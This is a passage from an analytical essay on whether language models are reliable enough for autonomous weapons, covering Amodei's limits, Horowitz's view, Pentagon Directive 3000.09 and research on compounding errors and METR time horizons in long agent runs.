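Amodei does not say how reliable a model would have to be. His statement gives no maximum error rate, no test and no comparison with human soldiers beyond a remark about their "critical judgment". The contract language that OpenAI published requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" but also gives no figure. Without a figure, nobody can show that a developer is wrong if it keeps saying "not yet", or that a government is wrong if it declares a model good enough.

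A usable threshold would need both a percentage and a definition of what counts as an error, since striking a bus is worse than missing a truck. It would also need to specify the conditions, such as smoke or jamming, and how long the model must work without help.

Amodei has a partial reply. In the WBUR interview he said that current systems are "nowhere near" reliable enough, and a person can know that a system falls far short without knowing exactly how reliable it needs to be. In emails to the Pentagon he based the limits on Anthropic's knowledge of its models' failures, and he said in his statement that the company had offered joint research to make the models more reliable, which the Pentagon did not accept. But the reply gets weaker as models improve. He made his judgement in February 2026, and without a threshold nobody can tell how much of the gap later models have closed.

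The missing evidence might resemble the testing done on driverless cars. Transformer points out that Waymo collected data over millions of miles and ran rigorous evaluations under human supervision, and that its cars still work only in carefully mapped areas. No one has done the same for language models in combat. The results would also go out of date faster in combat than on the road, because an enemy can change tactics.

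### Target lists that a person approves

Other critics think Amodei draws the line in the wrong place. In his statement, he accepts partly autonomous weapons and the use of Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning. A model in those roles could help produce a list of targets, as long as a person approves each strike. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says that such systems have in effect automated targeting, even though they fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. Khlaaf argues that attention to companies' red lines distracts from the inaccuracy of generative AI in any targeting role.

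Batt argues in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight* (2026) that the harm has already happened, because people approve machine-generated targets within seconds. She cites the war in Iran, where US forces reportedly used Claude, and says that keeping a person in the process has not made the strikes lawful.

Amodei could reply that a person who can reject a bad recommendation provides a safeguard that a fully autonomous weapon lacks. Asaro concedes that having a person select from a list is the kind of supervision campaigners have asked for, but says that how thoroughly anyone vets the list is a separate question. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the case for letting it recommend them depends on people noticing its mistakes.

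### Rules based on what a system does

The word "autonomous" complicates this debate because, as Tan notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider that about 40 armed forces have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s. Many of these weapons follow fixed rules, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would remove ship defence guns that few people object to.

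In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose regulating systems by how they behave. A system would need extra oversight if it depended on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets or failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and if that machine learning contributed to decisions or advice about lethal force, "with or without human oversight". These criteria would exclude a gun that follows fixed rules, but they would cover a language model that recommends targets, which closes the gap that Asaro describes.

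The proposal also calls for the thresholds that Amodei leaves out. Governments would agree on international standards for how well a system must perform when conditions change, for example when a model trained on vehicles in forests has to recognise them in a desert. A permanent but voluntary body would revise the standards as new failures appeared. Simmons-Edler and colleagues leave the figures to that process, and each government would test its own systems, so a state in a hurry to deploy a weapon could approve one that others would reject.

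They find a similar lack of detail in Directive 3000.09. It calls for another review after a "substantial" update to a model but does not define the term, so an office could retrain a targeting model and decide that the change was too small to require a new review. They would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions or commanding human soldiers, without waiting for better models or tests.

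## The view that armed forces should decide, under existing law

Some defence officials and scholars would let armed forces decide how much to delegate to weapons. Armed forces already make this decision when they fire a homing missile or switch a ship's gun to automatic, and the law of war governs the result however much they delegate. On this view, nobody needs to set a special limit for new technology in advance, because commanders, engineers and military lawyers can judge each system and each use. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewriting of Directive 3000.09, makes a careful case of this kind for autonomous weapons, though not for language models.

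### Forty years of weapons that select targets

Since the 1980s, armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets, and Horowitz accepts that these carry risks. For instance, nobody supervises a radar-seeking missile after launch, and the radar it finds might be on the roof of a school. But in an interview with Schneider, he judged such weapons far better than the area bombing of the Second World War, because greater accuracy generally means fewer civilian deaths.

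Newer munitions can fly to an area and use an image recogniser to search for targets such as Russian tanks. Horowitz would field such a weapon once it performs as well as existing ones or better. Unlike Amodei's statement, this standard at least specifies a comparison. Horowitz trusts commanders to apply it because their own lives depend on weapons that work. But that gives them a stronger incentive to prevent failures that endanger their own troops or let the enemy escape than to prevent a mistake that kills strangers on a bus.

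### Jamming, speed and adversaries

Most drones need a continuous radio link to an operator. When jamming cuts the link, most of them fall or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Some Ukrainian drones can now finish an attack by themselves if they lose the link in the last kilometre, using a library of permitted targets. A rule requiring a person to approve the strike at that moment would make these drones useless under jamming.

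Some attacks also come too fast for a person to approve each shot. When many missiles approach a ship at once, for example, an operator can switch the Phalanx gun to automatic. Paul Scharre, who writes on military AI, told 80,000 Hours that some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", when the pace of war outruns human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting manual with a similar forecast, that speed and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg saw the text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes it.

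British officials emphasise how adversaries might behave. Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana* reports that Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told a drone forum in Riga that people should normally supervise, but that forces must be able to remove human supervision in some circumstances because opponents may not accept the same limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that one defence official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

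Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in targeting, a phrase open to very different readings. The Ministry of Defence began reviewing its rules on autonomy in February 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*. Britain has told a UN body that it has no autonomous weapons outside human supervision and does not plan to have any. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson wrote in October 2026 that a new government had increased its commitment to military AI.

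A rival's use of autonomous weapons is a real threat, but it is not evidence that the weapons can distinguish soldiers from civilians. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts a New York Times investigation which found that operators had steered the drone towards the station and that its software then picked the specific target, apparently propane tanks. Estimates of Russia's lead also vary. *Defining Autonomy* describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, yet also concludes that nobody has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. The paper recommends that the United States start experimenting in its own exercises, which would not require delegating anything in war.

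Jamming and speed are also weaker arguments for language models than for autonomy in general. A small image recogniser can guide a weapon over the last kilometre if jamming cuts its link to the operator, and a large language model that takes seconds to answer is a poor choice for shooting down missiles. A language model could help more with planning, where reports arrive faster than staff can read them. But a pause for human review during planning usually causes only a delay, whereas during a missile attack it could lead to the loss of a ship.

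Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions that make autonomy useful, such as cut communications, are also the ones where fragile models are most dangerous and operators are most inclined to trust them. The advocacy group wants Congress to legislate a minimum level of human involvement. In May a Ukrainian drone hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, and TecnoAndroid mentions Russian jamming of the drone's autonomous systems as a possible cause.

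### Tired soldiers and responsible commanders

Soldiers also kill the wrong people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls serving in a Ranger platoon that was twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Software does not get tired or frightened. If a tested machine made fewer mistakes than exhausted soldiers, insisting on using soldiers would lead to more civilian deaths. Ramos nevertheless argues for human judgement.

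Supporting the argument from human error requires error rates for people and machines under the same conditions, and Horowitz offers none for language models. The comparison must also account for scale, because a flaw in a model can recur in every drone that depends on it, while one soldier's misjudgement usually affects one engagement.

Horowitz argues that people are legally responsible for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone. A trained commander has to decide that using a particular weapon in a particular place is lawful. Horowitz adds that Pentagon rules on the use of force, tied to treaty obligations, keep people involved in battlefield decisions. These rules are separate from Directive 3000.09, which governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons.

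This arrangement depends on commanders being able to predict roughly what a weapon will do. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and a commander who relied on a model that had passed its tests may have acted with neither. Punishing the commander would also not undo the strike. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, whom TecnoAndroid quotes, expects weaker human supervision to strain the rules on responsibility and predictability.

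### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive does not specify what level is appropriate, so a commander may exercise that judgment when launching a weapon rather than when the weapon picks a target.

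The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including guns that defend a crewed ship under an operator's supervision.

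The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the last revision that the phrase had never appeared in Pentagon policy. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for reviewers and a working group, but no major new limits. The directive also has no separate rule for language models.

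Review under the directive may also miss the software that matters most here, the orchestrator that assigns targets to a swarm of drones. *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to the drone or munition, although the directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Officials who use the term this way could review every drone and never review the orchestrator. The paper would extend the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets.

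President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year after that. The Pentagon had released no new text by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. As of early December, the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

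The memorandum also requires all military AI to be controllable, which it defines to mean that people can monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either once an enemy has jammed a drone's link. The new directive will have to resolve that conflict, perhaps by treating limits set before launch as a form of control.

### The Pentagon's plans and its record

Horowitz's argument depends on the Pentagon following its own rules while its leaders want to move faster. The January 2026 AI strategy promises an "AI-first" force "across all components", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements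 were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Those principles come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The survey therefore does not show that anyone skipped a required weapons review. But without monitoring, an army might never learn that a model performs worse in the field than it did in tests.

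The revised targeting manual anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements are consistent only if the manual is describing future systems and the official was describing current ones. The manual also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions, but contains none.

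On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A team called Project Agincourt is to have it operating by 1 October 2027. In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders set a 7 January deadline for nominating a commander (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The Senate would have to confirm the nominee, and some of the powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

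According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the same leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon expands. Combat is the most realistic test available, but measuring a model's errors in combat partly means counting people the army has already struck by mistake.

Some commanders are more cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, can see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but he told a conference that people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP.

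### Language models are not missile seekers

Horowitz told Schneider that language models "aren't right for this" and that Anthropic is probably correct about the models' limits in autonomous weapons. He also said the Pentagon was not using them this way or talking about doing so. That may have been true of weapons in service, but the drone swarm contest then under way was meant to extend to "launch to termination", though this did not settle which software would release a weapon.

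Introducing the interview, Schneider says the real danger lies less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. That concern applies to decision support, where the Pentagon is already expanding its use of AI. NDTV reports that in June the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting, with human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) suggests that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may decline as people gain experience with AI.

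The comparison with older weapons fails because engineers can test those weapons far more completely than they can test an orchestrator. A radar seeker measures a few properties of a signal and can do little except steer towards its source. If five properties each had ten relevant levels (invented figures), a simulation could run all 100,000 combinations. An orchestrator takes free text as input. If each word of a 20-word order had only ten plausible options, there would be 10²⁰ possible orders, before counting camera images and reports from other machines. With ten possible commands at each step, a 30-step mission could also unfold in 10³⁰ ways.

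Testers can estimate a system's error rate from a sample instead of trying every case, but the estimate holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Those conditions are much easier to specify for a seeker than for an orchestrator. The tank-hunting munition falls between the two. Its camera can capture almost any scene, but the munition can only attack or keep looking, and its classification of one image need not affect the next. A language model's earlier outputs, by contrast, shape its later ones.

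An army could make the precedent fit better by restricting a model to a fixed set of commands, one type of target, a small area and a short time. But the tighter the restrictions, the less the army gains from using the model instead of an image recogniser and ordinary software.

### The facts in dispute

No experiment can settle whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Four other disagreements depend at least partly on evidence:

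- Whether errors grow during a long run. If one mistake makes the next more likely, success on short missions is poor evidence for long ones. If models reliably correct themselves, the case for "not yet" weakens.
- What models choose when they can use force. Commanders can responsibly delegate only if a model keeps to lawful targets and does not escalate as the situation changes.
- Whether people catch a model's mistakes. Amodei accepts targeting support if a person approves each strike, while Khlaaf expects people to approve most of what the software recommends.
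- Whether tests can prove enough before deployment. Horowitz's position depends on testing, while Khlaaf doubts that models can handle situations outside their training data.

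## Whether errors grow as decisions accumulate

A model that directs several drones for an afternoon may make hundreds of decisions, such as which vehicle to send, which report to rely on and whether a truck is the one it detected earlier. Even a model that is right almost every time will probably make a mistake in a run that long. Researchers have begun to measure how soon the first mistake occurs and whether one mistake makes the next more likely, mostly using non-military tasks.

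### How small error rates compound

The simplest estimate assumes that the model gets each step right with the same probability p, its per-step accuracy, whatever happened at the other steps. It also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, so one error makes the whole run fail. The chance of getting all n steps right is then pⁿ.

A model with 99% accuracy on each decision gets through 200 decisions without an error only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). At 99.9% accuracy, this rises to about 82%. A 95% chance of no errors requires about 99.974% accuracy, or one mistake in roughly 3,900 decisions.

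The formula also gives a model's horizon, the longest run it can complete without failure at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Per-step accuracy | Error-free runs of 200 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 82% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.974% | 95% | about 2,700 steps | 39 steps |
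| 99.99% | 98% | about 6,900 steps | 100 steps |

A model that is 99.9% accurate at each step can run for about 693 steps if failure in half of all runs is acceptable, but only about ten if the limit is one run in a hundred. At any accuracy, the 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, so it is a very misleading guide to how long a weapon could safely run.

Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from this arithmetic, and both follow from the formula. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models generate text one token at a time). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the horizon ten times as long, although a gain of less than one percentage point looks like slow progress on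 a test of single questions. They went on to test whether accuracy stays constant during a run.

### A long task with no planning in it

The researchers wanted to measure how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, so they chose a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer at once without writing out any reasoning.

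All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. By the formula, a mistake in half of all runs within 15 steps corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95% per step, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first step. Part of that drop may come from the test's design, because the total starts at zero, so the first step needs no real addition.

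The accuracy of individual steps also kept falling as the runs went on. The researchers counted a step as correct if the model updated its own previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong. An old mistake was therefore not counted again, so the decline means that the model was making new mistakes more often.

### Long context and self-conditioning

As a run continues, its record gets longer and accumulates the model's mistakes. Either could cause the decline. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer was correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from the length of the context. If they then made more of the answers wrong while keeping the length the same, any further loss had to come from the errors.

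Both effects appeared. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, the models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose, including in the very large models. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning.

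Earlier mistakes can make a language model more likely to err again, probably because it learned to predict text, and a page of wrong sums is more likely than a page of correct ones to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency is useful when a user gives a model a few examples and expects it to follow the pattern.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Developers train these versions by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such training directs a model toward success at the task instead of a likely continuation of the text. The software also deletes old reasoning from the context, which may help because the model then approaches each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model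 to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so self-conditioning may be a much smaller problem for them than for the models in the first experiment. But reasoning takes time, and a small model on a drone may not have enough time to do it. Fury's vehicles ran models of about 10 billion parameters, which is in the size range where self-conditioning appeared. It is unclear whether those models reasoned before acting.

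The addition task also made recovery unusually easy. Every word was still in the context, so a reasoning model could presumably ignore its earlier totals and add everything up again. A drone cannot observe a crossing as it was an hour ago, so if a bus was reported as a truck, reasoning about the record will not reveal the mistake.

Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to recheck the total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room in their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing because they sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped a good deal, but only because a running total requires no older information. A mission might require it, for example if a report from three hours earlier had identified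 a building as a school.

Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotated records of failed runs, looking for agents that kept repeating their own earlier mistakes. They found similar behavior in about 48% of failures in a simulated household, 33% in an online shopping task and 20% in a test of general assistants. They caution that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks, so the percentages are rough.

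### How many steps models could manage in 2025

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words in a single message and measured the longest list whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Models that answered without reasoning managed only a few words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

These results are for models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do much better. GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step. At that rate, it would complete 200 steps without error about 98% of the time, and just under 100 steps 99% of the time. A mission whose steps were as easy as adding two-digit numbers would therefore already have been fairly safe in 2025. Identifying vehicles through smoke is much harder, and a model is unlikely to be as accurate at it.

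### Which errors increase

In a later experiment, some abilities deteriorated during a run while others held. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 process 400 records in a row without reasoning first. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy a code, raise a counter by one and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs on one computer, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Accuracy on the sums showed no clear decline, although the data could not rule out a moderate one.

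The model became much less reliable at recognising repeated codes as runs went on. In runs with no such error so far, the chance of one was 0.19% per step in the first half and 1.1% in the second. Part of the increase came from repeats that appeared 150 or 300 steps after the code was first shown, which were only possible late in a run. The rest came from false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as already seen. It did this for 1 of 3,860 new codes before step 200 and 39 of 3,740 after it. A drone with the same weakness might mistake a newly arrived car for one it had earlier classified as hostile.

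Serval also added irrelevant text before each record, which made the counter, previously perfect, fail in all 20 runs. This is worrying for military use, because a real mission would fill the context with reports irrelevant to the next decision. In another experiment, Serval altered the record so that the counter was ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in every run. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

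Ordinary software can supply a correct count and track how many munitions remain and where each drone is, but it has no equally reliable way to tell whether a vehicle is civilian. The study tested one small model that answered without reasoning, so it is better evidence of how errors can persist than of how often they would in a leading model.

### METR's 27-hour horizon

Results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models on complete pieces of work, are much more encouraging about long runs. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt them. It fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time a person needs, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had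 reached horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024.

Progress this fast is evidence against the claim that compounding errors make long tasks impossible for language models. An agent working on a large program can make many mistakes and still succeed, because it can run the program, see that something is broken and fix it. Newer models can complete longer tasks partly because they are better at finding and fixing their mistakes.

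The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its method had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

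Models also do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judgements of proportionality, which have no set of correct answers to check against, are closer to these tasks than to fixing a program.

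OpenAI's records of its own research also support this. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that by October 2026 agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success on everyday work therefore drops below half at a few hours, well short of 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between such data and projections from METR's chart is growing. Even so, OpenAI's agents improved very quickly, from 23% and 13% in March.

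### From half of all tasks to 99%

A programmer can use an agent that succeeds half the time by discarding its failures. A weapon needs far higher reliability, but METR does not publish 99% horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 99% of the time. METR (2026) explained in January that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks, almost none of them faulty, for each range of task lengths. Anyone who wants a 99% figure has to extrapolate from the 50% one.

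In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that METR's early data fitted a constant failure rate. An agent has the same chance of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of completing the task is therefore pⁿ, where p is its chance of getting through one of those minutes without failing and n is the number of minutes. This gives each agent a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours would complete a quarter of 54-hour tasks. It would complete 99% of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes, which is 1/69 of its half-life.

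Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton modelled the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where λ sets the overall scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, and failures are concentrated early if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents.

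Compared with a constant failure rate and the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate makes success more likely on tasks longer than that horizon but less likely on shorter tasks, where high reliability matters. When failures come early, shortening a task prevents few of them. With k at 0.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies a 99% horizon of about 1.4 minutes. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long, or roughly half an hour in this case. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

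OpenAI's figures allow a rough check on whether the failure rate is constant. If it were, doubling the length of an assignment would square the chance of success, so 46% on two-to-four-hour assignments would become about 21% on four-to-eight-hour ones. The reported figure was 35%, closer to the roughly 31% that Hamilton's curve predicts with k at 0.6. This is only modest support for the revised model, because the two groups of assignments may differ in ways other than length.

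Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason to distrust the 23-minute figure. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that took people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the AI systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. An agent that fails a few per cent of 30-minute tasks may therefore fail five-minute tasks almost as often. A commander could not count on shorter missions alone to make a model safe.

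Hamilton's falling failure rate and the rising error rate that Sinha and colleagues found can both be right, because they measured different things. Sinha and colleagues followed individual runs and found that accuracy declined. Hamilton compared success rates across tasks of different lengths, and some tasks are much harder for a given model than others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

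A mixture like this can produce a falling failure rate even if no run becomes safer as it continues. Suppose a model always fails within the first few minutes on half of its missions and never fails on the others. The failure rate across all missions drops sharply after those minutes because only the easy missions are left. An operator who saw a drone perform well for an hour would have some reason to think the mission was easy, but no reason to think the model was improving. If the situation then changed, that hour would be poor evidence of how the drone would perform next.

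### From programming to combat

A 27-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long a person would take, not how long a model can work alone. METR notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The same 27 hours of human work might take an agent a few hundred steps or many thousands, so converting the horizon into a per-step accuracy requires a record of what the agent did.

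Much military work consists of short tasks that a model would repeat many times. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, checking 1,000 vehicles at a crossing is a task of a few seconds done 1,000 times. A long horizon in METR's sense is therefore little evidence of how many of those vehicles a model would misidentify. Such a horizon is more relevant to planning, where each step builds on earlier ones.

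In its January note, METR reported that models' horizons were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. If that gap still held, a 27-hour horizon in software would correspond to between 16 and 40 minutes of visual work, still at 50% success. The comparison used models from 2025, and vision has improved since. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

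METR's tasks also lack some of the main difficulties of combat. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. None of METR's tasks involves other autonomous agents, whereas a military system faces an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Mistakes carry a penalty in very few of the tasks, and few require careful use of a limited resource, while a drone has one battery and perhaps one warhead.

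The last difference affects the figures most. METR scores what the agent has produced at the end, so an agent that breaks a program ten times and repairs it ten times gets full marks. A test scored the same way would record a success for a drone that struck a bus and then found and destroyed the right truck.

### Correction, clustering and the strike

The formula pⁿ can overestimate or underestimate reliability. It underestimates reliability if the model repairs its mistakes. If a model is right at 99% of steps and notices and fixes 90% of its errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 ends in a lasting error. The chance of getting through 200 steps without a lasting error is then 82%, compared with 13% if the model fixed none. To reach 95%, it would have to fix about 97.4% of its errors in time.

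Whether a model can correct an earlier error depends heavily on what information it receives. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. In programming, a failed test supplies that evidence within seconds. In a reconnaissance mission, a second drone might photograph the same vehicle from another angle and show that it has passenger windows. But if the second drone runs the same model and has the first drone's report in its context, its answer is much less independent than it appears.

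Correction must also come before the strike. Suppose ten of the 200 decisions are strikes and the model chooses each target correctly 99% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong strike is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%, even if the model corrects every mistake in the other 190 decisions, such as those about route planning or record keeping. That risk falls only if the model chooses targets more accurately, if it makes fewer strikes, or if something outside the model stops the wrong ones.

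The formula also goes wrong when errors cluster. If 1% of decisions are wrong on average, a 200-decision mission contains an average of two errors. If those errors are independent, about 13% of missions are flawless and fewer than one in 10,000 contains ten or more errors. Now suppose that 95% of missions are flawless and that the model gets a fifth of its decisions wrong in the other 5%. The average error rate is still 1%, but one mission in twenty has about 40 errors.

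Self-conditioning could produce this pattern. It begins only after the first error, so it makes flawed runs worse without lowering the chance of a flawless one. If accuracy fell from 99% to 90% after an error at step 50, the remaining 150 steps would contain about 15 more errors instead of one or two. Accuracy loss from long context, by contrast, can cause the first error. In Serval's results, Qwen3-32B tended to fail either completely or not at all, which hints that errors may cluster more in larger models.

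For weapons, clustered errors are probably worse than scattered ones. A commander who sees 19 clean missions may relax supervision before a twentieth in which the model fails repeatedly. Errors can also cluster across machines that run the same model. If the model consistently fails on certain cases, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, sending more drones or asking the model again will not help. But a cluster is easier to detect than an isolated mistake. Software that compared the model's reports with an independent sensor could halt the mission after the second or third disagreement, though that would be too late if the first error was a strike.

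### A measurement that would help settle it

To find out whether errors grow as decisions accumulate, armed forces could run long simulated missions in which the testers know what every object is. The testers would score every decision, including those that turned out not to matter, and record whether anyone could still have reversed it. They would need to use the same model, reasoning time, sensors and control software as the weapon. The software matters because, as Chen and colleagues note, the same model can complete much longer tasks when the program around it is better.

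Testers should present the same vehicle at step 10 in some runs and at step 500 in others, to separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the situation. Serval's experiment could not fully separate the two because the hardest repeats occurred only late. Testers should also alter the history, as Sinha and colleagues did, so that some runs reach step 500 with a correct record and others with a few planted mistakes, such as a bus that an earlier report labelled a truck. The difference in accuracy would show how much earlier errors raise the chance of later ones, and the runs with planted mistakes would show how many of those mistakes the model corrects before it fires.

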